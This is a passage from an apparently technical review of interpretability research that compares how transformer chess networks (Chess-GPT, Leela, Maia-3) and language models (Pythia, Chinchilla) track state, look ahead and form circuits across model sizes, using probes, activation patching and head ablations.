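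That last result relies on three assumptions. The network's width may grow only polynomially with T, its numbers have a precision of about log T bits, and two classes of computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Roughly, TC⁰ covers what circuits of fixed depth can compute, and NC¹ covers what circuits of logarithmic depth can. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but no one has proved it. The result also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out an 8-layer network that tracks every chess game of up to 100 moves.

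The positive results are also hard to apply directly to chess. The general pairing construction needs a residual stream about as wide as the number of states, and chess has far more positions than any network's residual stream has dimensions. A chess network would instead have to represent the effects of moves square by square, as in the example above.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give more concrete figures. Their construction for a standard transformer uses

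4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, which is 29 for 64 tokens and 33 for 128. They then trained networks with 6 to 24 layers to track reorderings of five objects, and measured the longest input on which the best network of each depth was still at least 95% accurate. Depth d and length n roughly followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, a network with 8 layers handles about 31 tokens and one with 16 layers handles about 99. Width helped much less. In six-layer networks, doubling the stream from 512 to 1,024 numbers added only about seven tokens. So if a chess network used pairing, going from 8 to 16 layers could let it track much more of a game.

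A network that could represent a method might still not learn it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 of these machines, with inputs of length 100, and the best of 20 runs passed 99% accuracy on each. But on the light-switch problem, accuracy dropped when flips became more or less common than in training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tasks with nearly the same structure. Transformers handle longer inputs much better on one than on the other, and no existing theory explained the difference.

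The training signal matters too. Most of these experiments gave the network the correct state after every input, whereas Chess-GPT gets only moves. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) concludes that transformers need frequent state labels, after a 280-million-parameter transformer failed to learn five-object reorderings from records of running code. But Liu and colleagues got 99.6% accuracy on a five-object task with labels that gave only part of the state. Chess moves also reveal part of the state, since a legal move must start from an occupied square.

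### Why identity is harder than occupancy

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that chess in UCI contains the five-object problem. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Black then swaps the pieces on a8 and c8 in six moves, while a white piece shuffles between a1 and b1:

a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8, a6a8

The same squares are occupied before and after. The count is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on both a8 and c8, so counting arrivals and departures can't detect any change. To find the rook, the network has to follow individual pieces. Similar sequences can swap any two of the five pieces, and enough swaps can put them in any order. A transformer of fixed depth therefore can't track every possible chess game in UCI, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

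The proof requires games played without the draw-by-repetition rule, and people don't play hundreds of moves of this kind. Merrill and colleagues also say that standard notation may make the problem easier. PGN names the piece in each move, so the argument applies less directly to Chess-GPT than to a network trained on UCI.

The same paper warns against reading too much into the distinction between solvable and unsolvable problems. The researchers measured how many layers a transformer needed to reach 90% accuracy at various lengths. The number rose with length for both the unsolvable five-object problem and a solvable problem with the same number of states. Even if a fixed-depth method exists for the solvable problem, transformers may not learn it easily.

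The chess networks of Walker and Lyons, which read UCI, did better than a strict pairing method would allow. The table gives the share of game states that their transformers got completely right:

| Layers | Human games | Random games cut to the same lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 39.1% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 99.96% | 97.4% |

If each stage takes one layer, four layers of pairing cover only 16 moves, but these games average 69. The four-layer network must do much of this another way, perhaps by averaging and by searching for a piece's latest move. Most pieces move only a few times in a game, so the chains it has to follow are usually short. These networks also got wider as they got deeper, so the improvement isn't due to depth alone.

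### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied the internal workings of networks trained on the permutation task. Each token reorders three or five objects, and the network has to give the resulting order after every token. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and trained it further on sequences of 100 reorderings.

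They compared four methods: updating one token at a time, solving the whole problem in a fixed number of layers, pairing, and a mixture that finds the parity before pairing. Parity is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach the current order. To tell the methods apart, they trained probes at every layer and used a form of activation patching. They changed the first token, then copied one layer's activations from the original run into the changed run, for all positions up to some point. They measured how many positions they had to copy to restore the original answer.

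Some networks matched the pairing method and others matched the mixture. In both groups, the number of positions to copy grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each stage joins longer runs. The researchers found no sign of one-at-a-time updating. They also didn't find the fixed-depth method, even for three objects, where one exists. They caution that a network must match these patterns if it uses a given method, but matching them doesn't prove that it does.

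In the mixed networks, some early heads attended almost exclusively to tokens that change the parity. By about the second layer, a probe on the three-object task gave the correct order a probability of about 1/3, the value expected from parity alone. A chess network could similarly use averaging heads to find which squares are occupied and later layers to work out which piece is on each.

Architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which method a network learned. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between pairing and the mixture. Pythia networks tended to learn pairing if they had been pretrained on text and the mixture if they had not. Sometimes two networks learned different methods when only the order of their training data differed. Training first on parity led to the mixture, and training first on artificial documents with a few recurring topics led to pairing.

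Network size had little effect on which method the networks learned. This is the most direct evidence here that a larger network need not switch methods, but the researchers classified the networks in the size comparison by their errors partway through training, without probing and patching each one. If one 8-layer chess network and one 16-layer chess network use different methods, the cause could be their random starting weights rather than their depth. Researchers would need to compare several networks of each depth to separate the two effects.

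### Whether larger language models use their extra layers differently

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen-2.5 language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer at which a model mostly stops adding or erasing features and starts strengthening existing ones. One measure was the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream, which changes from negative to positive at that point. Another used the logit lens to find where the difference between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on school maths problems:

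| Parameters | Layers | Change in cosine similarity | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | Layer 20 (75%) | Layer 22 (82%) |
| 7 billion | 28 | Layer 20 (75%) | Layer 25 (93%) |
| 14 billion | 48 | Layer 32 (69%) | Layer 41 (88%) |
| 32 billion | 64 | Layer 46 (73%) | Layer 58 (92%) |

By the first measure, the change comes about three-quarters of the way through the model at every model size. The researchers conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers. They also report that harder problems don't make a model use more of its depth.

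In both chess networks that Karvonen compared, the board representation was also most accurate three-quarters of the way through. The resemblance is suggestive, but the measures are different, and networks with the same proportion could still use different methods. A network with twice as many layers could use two for each stage of pairing, or make the same corrections in smaller steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) separates these possibilities for language models, whose layers can build new features from earlier ones or gradually refine the same features.

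The measures are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit-lens measure gave layer 20 on a language task and layer 1 on the maths problems. Training may also change how much depth a model uses. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), further training on arithmetic seemed to make a 3-billion-parameter model compute in deeper layers. A network trained only on chess might therefore use its layers differently from a general language model.

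### What to look for in an 8-layer and a 16-layer chess network

The patching test of Li, Guo and Andreas could work on chess with pairs of games that differ in one early move. In this constructed pair, White's second move brings either the bishop or the queen to d2, and every other token is the same:

d2d4 d7d5 **c1d2** g8f6 d2f4 e7e6 f4g3

d2d4 d7d5 **d1d2** g8f6 d2f4 e7e6 f4g3

The piece on g3 is a bishop in the first game and a queen in the second. Researchers would copy activations from the first game into the second, for all positions up to some move, and check which cutoff moves make a probe at the end predict a bishop on g3. Longer games would give a clearer pattern. Both games have to be written in UCI, because PGN would identify the piece each time it moved.

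The table gives the pattern that each method should leave in simple form. For pairing, it assumes two layers per stage.

| Method | Probe accuracy, 8 layers | Probe accuracy, 16 layers | Positions to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per layer | Correct up to move 8 | Correct up to move 16 | One more with each layer |
| Fixed averaging | Complete after the first few layers | Complete after the same few layers | Few at first, then suddenly the whole game, at the same layer in both |
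| Corrected rules | Improves gradually at all stages of the game | Improves for longer, or in smaller steps | No clear boundary, with partial effects from many positions |
| Pairing | Correct up to about move 16 | Correct up to about move 256 | Doubles with each stage |

Chess-GPT's results count against two of these patterns. Its internal board is accurate well beyond move 16, which rules out processing one move per layer. Its accuracy also peaks at a later layer in the deeper network. A fixed averaging method that finished as early as possible would peak at the same layer in both networks. The results fit better with gradual correction, or with a form of pairing that uses more layers per stage when they are available.

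The permutation networks were nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Walker and Lyons's six-layer transformer declined more gradually in random games, from 99.99% of states correct in the first 20 positions to 89.8% around position 90 and 80.0% around position 170. This gradual decline looks more like the result of approximate rules than of exact pairing, although unfamiliar positions and the move counters could also cause it.

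Plotting probe accuracy by layer and move number would be more informative than Karvonen's per-layer averages. If the board decoded from each layer becomes less accurate after some point in the game, as in Othello-GPT, researchers could measure how far that point shifts from one layer to the next. A shift of a constant number of moves per layer would suggest step-by-step updating, while a doubling of the move number every layer or two would suggest pairing.

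## Attention heads in chess networks that are given the board

Leela's network and Maia-3 receive the position as input, so their attention heads can immediately start computing which pieces attack or defend which squares, and what would follow from a move. For example, a head could move information from a bishop on d3 to the pawn it attacks on h7.

When each square has its own token, researchers can also plot a head's attention weights on a chessboard, seen from the side of the player to move.

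In Chessformer, the design behind Maia-3 and the newer Leela networks, each attention score is a sum of two parts:

score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + B(i, j)

The dot product compares the contents of two squares. B is a bias that depends on where the squares are. The network computes B for each position by mixing a fixed stock of templates. Monroe and colleagues measured how much each part varies over 30,000 positions:

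| Average correlation of attention maps | Bias | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias mostly encodes geometry, such as which squares are a knight's move away. The dot product mostly marks the same important pieces from every square. In one example, the bias picks out the squares a rook could reach from c1, and together with the dot product it links the rook to a pinned black knight on c5.

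Like the weights of an averaging head, the bias changes little with the input, but it isn't constant. In head L14H11 of a 191-million-parameter Leela network, the bias covers many kinds of movement early in the game and mostly king moves late, so a researcher who looked only at endgames would probably classify it as a king-move head.

### Looking two moves ahead

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network represents future moves before it outputs a move. They used a version with 15 layers, 24 heads per layer and 109 million parameters, and ran it without its usual search program. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

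In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White's knight goes to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook goes to h4 with checkmate. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows. Leela computes a move's logit from two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. They guessed that the network would also store a future move on that move's squares, which here would mean h4.

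To test this with activation patching, the researchers needed pairs of positions whose differences matter mainly to a player who looks ahead. They used a smaller, weaker Leela network to find them. They started with 900,000 online puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that the main network could solve and the weaker one couldn't. They then tried many small changes to each puzzle's board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that had a large effect on the main network's choice but a small effect on the weaker network's output.

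They then patched activations from the changed position into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell. Patching the changed square had the largest effect in early layers. The third move's landing square (h4 in the example) became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square (g6) had the largest effect in the last layers.

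In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For a move that starts at 50%, the odds fall from 1 to

e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15

which is a probability of about 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among the 61 squares that were neither the changed square nor one of the two landing squares. It averaged only 0.55, even though taking a maximum favours those squares.

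Head L12H12 seems to carry much of this information from h4 to g6. When the researchers patched one head at a time, L12H12 had a much larger average effect than any other. They then set to zero one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights (15 × 24 × 4,096), the one in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, the effect of removing the single weight was below 1.5, so the network probably has other routes for the same information.

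### Heads that follow the pieces

Other heads in the same network have attention patterns that look like the legal moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues inspected the patterns by hand and counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, or 78 of the network's 360 heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. They found at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because rook and bishop heads together cover the queen's moves.

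These heads could help the network work out what a future move would achieve. In the example, a rook on h4 would give checkmate, and a rook head could carry that information from h4 to the king's square. To test this, the researchers stopped every rook head from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4, where the rook starts. The network could still consider the rook move but had less information about its consequences. They did the same for other pieces, using puzzles whose solutions run beyond the third move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

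A probe gave a third kind of evidence. It has the same form as an attention score and predicts the third move's landing square t₃ from the first move's landing square t₁:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here h_y is the residual stream at square y, and U, V and c are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

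The choice of puzzles limits how far these results generalize. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. The selected puzzles also provide little evidence about smaller networks. The weaker Leela network might look ahead in easier puzzles, but the researchers had removed every puzzle it could solve.

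### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of the same network. Cruz sorted puzzles by giving each new landing square the next number. The knight sacrifice above is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. Different patterns depended on different heads:

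| Pattern | Landing squares | Heads with a strong patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands where the first move did, and the third move lands elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The third move lands where the reply did | None |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None |

In longer puzzles, L12H12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move's landing square. It responds to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether this pattern comes early or late in the line. Probes could still recover some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy. L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in the other lines.

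Cruz also collected 609 positions where the network gave two good moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the square where the third move of one line lands often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to compare at least two lines, although Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Because of these differences, a head in a larger network with the same function as L12H12 might look unimportant if researchers tested it mostly on 123 puzzles.

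### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to the 109-million-parameter Leela network. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the solution was the top move at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

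They repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and got similar results. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network, which also receives the seven previous positions, while Cruz used a version fine-tuned to receive only the current one. The mechanism therefore persists after this small change to the network.

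A later part of the network overrides the solution. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the solution was still the top move after the last attention layer, so the final MLP layer must have displaced it. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often with a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

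Two networks could therefore share a look-ahead mechanism but choose different moves because their later layers use its output differently. Comparing only their moves wouldn't reveal the shared mechanism.

### A wider Leela network

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of look-ahead tests on a Leela network of another size. Sandmann and colleagues found dropped solutions in several Leela networks but ran their causal tests on only one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes a larger Leela network, BT4, notes that the interpretability results it relies on come from the smaller T82.

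| | T82 | BT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 109 million | 191 million |
| Layers | 15 | 15 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 1,024 |
| Heads per layer | 24 | 32 |

The two networks have the same number of layers, so comparing them would mainly test the effect of width and extra heads, though their designs also differ slightly.

Lin and colleagues provide the closest evidence about the larger network. They replaced BT4's MLP layers with transcoders and its attention layers with a similar tool that splits the heads into many simpler units. Each unit, or feature, reads from other squares and writes in one fixed direction. Some of these features follow the movement of a piece:

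| Feature | Layer | Activations that fit the rule | Cases the feature catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares next to the player's king | 1 | 100% | 54.9% |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 7 | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |

BT4 thus computes relations like those that T82's piece-movement heads compute. But a feature is not a head, so we can't tell from the number of such features whether BT4 has more or fewer knight heads than T82.

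Their main example is a position in which White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3. When the researchers cut the link between the two squares in all three, the probability of the checkmate fell only to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's normal contribution reduced it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues think that features with similar jobs are spread over several layers, so removing any one of them has little effect.

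They also tested how the network represents Black's defence. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. Copying its activation to h7, which the rook doesn't defend, lowered the probability of the checkmate to 9.3%. Removing White's pawn from g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised it to 91.7%. The pawn seems to affect how the network evaluates the safety of White's position.

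There is less evidence for look-ahead in BT4. Lin and colleagues describe one position in which the features seem to follow the kind of look-ahead Jenner and colleagues found, but they didn't report a head that plays the same role as L12H12 across thousands of puzzles. They found that the features for a network's two most likely moves overlapped by 7.05%, compared with 0.17% for random features. The low overlap is consistent with Cruz's evidence that T82 evaluates alternatives partly in parallel.

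BT4 also resembles T82 in that the important information moves in later layers towards the squares of the chosen move. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both networks compute a move's logit only from those squares. The information therefore has to end up there however the earlier layers work.

### A "fork detector" in the smallest Maia-3

Litman ablated attention heads in two Maia-3 models, which is the closest thing to a size comparison among chess networks that are given the board. Both studies look at knight forks in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, so the opponent has to deal with the check and then loses the queen.

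The 5-million-parameter network has eight layers, numbered from zero, with eight heads each. Litman used the logit lens to find where a fork first gets a high score. About 92% of forks first got a high score just after the attention heads of layer 5, compared with 18% for the second-best move in the same positions. The figure was about 70% when a knight gave check without attacking a queen, and 32% when it attacked only the queen.

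Litman then removed the heads of layer 5 one at a time in 100 forks. Without L5H5, the fork's logit fell by 2.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and the fork stopped being the top move in 62 positions. No other head in the layer changed the logit by more than 0.14 or displaced the fork in more than 11 positions. A later run put the average fall for L5H5 at 2.78 logits. A fall of that size divides the move's odds against any other single move by

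e^2.78 ≈ 16

L5H5 does not seem to be a general fork detector. The evidence above is consistent with fork detection, but every position in that test involved a knight move, so the head might have responded to the knight instead of the fork. In a test on 250 positions where a pawn forks the king and queen, removing L5H5 changed the pawn move's logit by only +0.10.

Further tests varied what the knight move achieved. The table gives the average change in the move's logit when L5H5 is removed. A negative change means the head normally raises the logit, and a positive change means the head normally lowers it. A "hollow" attack is one that the opponent can safely ignore or easily answer.

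| Knight move | Change without L5H5 |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
| Good move that makes a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet move | −0.30 |
| Hollow attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Hollow attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Hollow attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Bad move that makes a real threat | +0.27 |
| Hollow attack on a queen | +0.56 |
| Bad quiet move | +0.78 |

L5H5 therefore seems to weight knight moves by how useful they are. It supports forks most and other useful moves less, and it suppresses moves that achieve nothing.

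The comparison of good and bad moves is partly circular. A "good" move is the network's own first choice, and a "bad" one ranks about tenth or lower with a probability of at most 2%. L5H5 helps determine those rankings, so the moves it favours are more likely to count as good. The hollow attacks are better evidence because they are defined by the pieces on the board.

### Knight forks in a larger Maia-3

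The 23-million-parameter network also has eight layers, but with 16 heads each. It takes Elo ratings as input, so the same weights can imitate weaker or stronger players. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The positions included 500 forks each by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks.

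Three heads stand out:

| Head | Where it attends | Effect on forks as Elo rises |
|---|---|---|
| L2H8 | Valuable pieces near each other on diagonals | Stays between 0.5 and 0.75 logits, for all four kinds of piece |
| L5H2 | Squares a knight's move away, especially those from which a knight could fork | Grows strongly for knights |
| L7H12 | A similar but more diffuse pattern | Grows strongly for knights |

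The effects of L5H2 and L7H12 grow four- to eightfold between Elo 700 and 2500. At 2500, they account for 30% of all heads' total effect on knight forks. Litman suggests that L2H8 computes something simple that is useful for every kind of fork, such as which pieces are vulnerable, while the later heads do more specialised work. These roles are tentative because the descriptions of where the heads attend come from a single position.

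L5H2 may correspond to L5H5 in the smaller network. Both heads are in layer 5 of eight, have attention patterns shaped like knight moves, and matter for knight forks.

### Why the two Maia-3 results don't yet test transfer

Those similarities don't show that the two heads do the same job. Litman studied the networks with different measures and didn't report, for individual heads in the larger network, the tests that changed the interpretation of L5H5.

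| | 5 million parameters | 23 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 64 | 128 |
| Elo setting | 2700 in the first ablation tests | 700 to 2500 |
| Measure of a head's effect | Average change in logit, with its sign | Average size of the change, ignoring its sign |
| Main figure | 2.78 logits for L5H5 | 30% of the total for L5H2 and L7H12 together |

Ignoring the sign of each logit change can greatly alter the average for a head that grades moves. If removing the head raises one move's logit by 1 and lowers another's by 1, the average change is 0, but the average absolute change is 1.

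The main figures are also hard to compare. The smaller network seems to rely on one head and the larger network on several, but this could come from the way the results are expressed. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the other 63 heads in the smaller network changes a fork's logit by 0.1 on average, ignoring the sign. L5H5's share of the total would then be

2.78 / (2.78 + 63 × 0.1) ≈ 31%

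That is almost the same as the combined share of L5H2 and L7H12 in the larger network. Calculating the real share requires measuring the effects of all 64 heads in the same way.

Comparing the two networks' results on forks could also mislead, because one result adds up logits and the other adds up changes in depth. In the smaller network, the fork's logit was close to the sum of a part for the check and a part for the attack on the queen, apart from about 1.5 extra logits at the end. In the larger network, skill affected depth more for a knight fork than for its two parts combined. These results could both be true of both networks.

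The networks differ in design as well as size. To save parameters, Monroe and colleagues simplified the geometric bias in the 5-million-parameter network. It averages information over the squares, whereas the larger networks use a learned projection. The change lowered accuracy in predicting human moves by only about 0.2 percentage points, but it could affect which heads learn the geometry of knight moves.

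If the explanation of L5H5 also holds for L5H2, its counterpart in the larger network, removing L5H2 should raise the logits of aimless knight moves, lower those of useful ones, and barely affect pawn forks. If L5H2 and L7H12 share this function, removing both should produce the pattern more clearly than removing either one. If L5H2 instead supports only forks, the two networks handle knight moves differently.

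Researchers can test this without training anything, because CSSLab's *Maia-3* repository offers the weights of the 5-, 23- and 79-million-parameter networks and a 3-million-parameter version. They could run the same knight moves through all four at the same Elo setting and record the signed effect of every head. They would also need a way to match heads by function.

### Stronger play depends on deeper heads

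The larger network also shows that the heads behind a move can change without any change in size. Litman measured the average depth of the heads that affect a move:

depth = Σ (layer number × total effect of its heads) / Σ (total effect of its heads)

If heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 6 have a total effect of 1, the average depth weighted by effect is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 then rises to 3, the average becomes (2 × 3 + 6 × 3) / 6 = 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before. Something similar seems to happen in Maia-3, where L2H8 keeps a roughly constant effect and deeper heads add to it.

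Between Elo 700 and 2500, the average depth for forks rose by between 0.52 and 0.88 layers:

| Forking piece | Increase in average depth, in layers |
|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 |
| Rook | 0.52 |
| Bishop | 0.55 |
| Knight | 0.88 |

The average depth rose at all 18 steps for all four pieces. Greater confidence in good moves can't fully explain this, because blunders that leave a piece undefended became less likely as Elo rose, yet their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. The logit lens gave a similar result without any ablation. Forks reached three-quarters of their final logit later in the network at higher Elo settings.

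Longer calculations don't seem to cause the shift. Checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts relative to other moves in the same positions. Moves that involve a knight or a combination of two pieces tended to shift more.

A comparison between sizes therefore has to use the same Elo setting, because otherwise an effect of skill could look like an effect of size. The setting matters most among weaker players. For knight forks, more than half of the increase came between 700 and 1100, and only about 0.1 layers of it came between 2000 and 2500. The gap between 2500 and the 2700 used in the smaller network is probably less of a problem than the difference in measures.

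Litman says initial results suggest that the depth shift also holds in the 5- and 79-million-parameter networks, but gives no figures for them. Even if the shift is the same size in all three networks, they need not have the same heads, because many combinations of heads could produce the same average depth.

### Pins in networks of 9 and 270 million parameters

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) compares two chess networks with a much larger difference in size. Both come from a family that DeepMind researchers trained to judge moves without searching through future positions. The study looks for a representation of absolute pins, where moving a piece would expose its own king to attack.

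In the 270-million-parameter network, a linear probe on its activations detected pins much better than probes on the raw board or on an untrained network. The study then took the difference between the average activations with and without a pin, and patched along that direction. This changed the network's estimate of the player's chances, though that may not mean the network uses its record of pins.

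A placebo test gave a reason for doubt. It used a direction for a broader fact, that the king is in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. Every absolute pin has this alignment, but the alignment can exist without a pin. For example, a white rook on e1 pins a black knight on e5 to the king on e8 if the squares between them are empty. If a black pawn is on e7, the rook and king are still aligned, but the knight is free to move.

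The placebo direction had a larger effect than the pin direction at the same strength, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Patching also rarely changed the network's recommended move, even when it changed the estimated chances. The patching result therefore doesn't show that the network's record of pins has a special role in choosing a move.

In both the 270-million and the 9-million-parameter networks, the probe was most accurate at a different layer from the one where patching had its largest effect. This similarity doesn't identify a shared mechanism. Which layers a researcher compares would depend on whether they match the networks by probe accuracy or by patching effect. And if the effect of patching comes mostly from something broader than pins, finding it again in a larger network wouldn't show that the larger network handles pins the same way.

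## Whether language-model circuits recur at larger sizes

Language-model researchers can study families of networks that differ only in size, of which chess researchers have few. The Pythia family, for example, has models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text.

Researchers can compare models of different sizes within one family, models of about the same size from different families, or copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. These comparisons are easy to confuse, but a circuit could recur in much larger models of the same family and still differ between families, or even between training runs of the same network.

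### One sentence through the circuit

The standard example is indirect-object identification. The network reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues first traced by hand how GPT-2 small does this. In outline, the circuit has three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has come up before. Duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier copy of the same word, and induction heads attend to the word that followed it.
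2. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

The usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the difference is 3, "Mary" is about 20 times (e³) as probable as "John". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, so the altered sentence can supply the activations for patching.

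### The same steps with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia networks with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, such as completing a date range with a later year, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the network's performance. They repeated the search at checkpoints saved during training on 300 billion tokens.

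To test whether the indirect-object algorithm was the same at each model size, researchers scored each step by dividing the effect of ablating the heads identified for that step by the effect of ablating every head that could influence it. In an invented example, if ablating the S-inhibition heads changes the logit difference by 0.6 through the name-movers, and ablating all the earlier heads changes it by 1.0, the score is 60%.

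The scores were generally above 50% in networks with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly level during training once the circuit had formed. The 70-million-parameter network never learned the task. A score of 50% means that unclassified heads account for half of a step's effect, so the three steps describe only the main route through these networks.

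The algorithm also differed slightly between models. The 160-million-parameter network had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while other sizes did. In Pythia, heads that lower the score of repeated words improve performance on the task, whereas in the original GPT-2 circuit they reduce it.

Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter network, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. The network's main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function late in training, just as a head six layers later gained it. Performance hardly changed. Since a head can lose its function within one network, sharing a layer and head number is poor evidence that heads in two networks of different sizes have the same function.

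Larger networks also used more heads and MLP layers for the same task. The correlation between a network's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.6 for choosing a pronoun, 0.72 for the indirect object and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for the date range. Tigges and colleagues suggest that extra heads mostly take on existing roles instead of becoming more specialised. If chess networks behave the same way, several heads in a larger Maia-3 might share the work that one head does in the smallest.

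### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter network

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the standard circuit-analysis tools to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, which requires the model to identify the right answer, then find and output the letter in front of it.

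Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another recovered almost all of the network's performance. Some of the heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. An earlier head, in layer 24, determines where they attend by bringing in information from the text of the correct answer.

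For ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough to describe each of these heads' queries, keys and values. The queries and keys seemed to encode an item's place in a list, such as "third option". But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account only partly explained the heads' behaviour. They also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when every route through the network was counted.

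Similarly, the chess head L5H5 looked like a fork detector until Litman tested it on other knight moves. An explanation that fits one set of inputs can fail on closely related inputs in a network of any size.

In an informal summary, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that their methods had no fundamental problems at this scale, although the engineering was painful. That is encouraging for the tools, but it isn't evidence that a circuit recurs. When they had to give the letter of the correct answer, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 68%, so the smaller models had no working circuit to compare with the largest model's.

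### Many circuits for one mechanism

Later work makes the shifting components look less worrying. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia networks with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The network reads a string of unrelated words, then the first few words again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time. They searched for circuits separately with words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixed sample. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each network, which produced 75 circuits.

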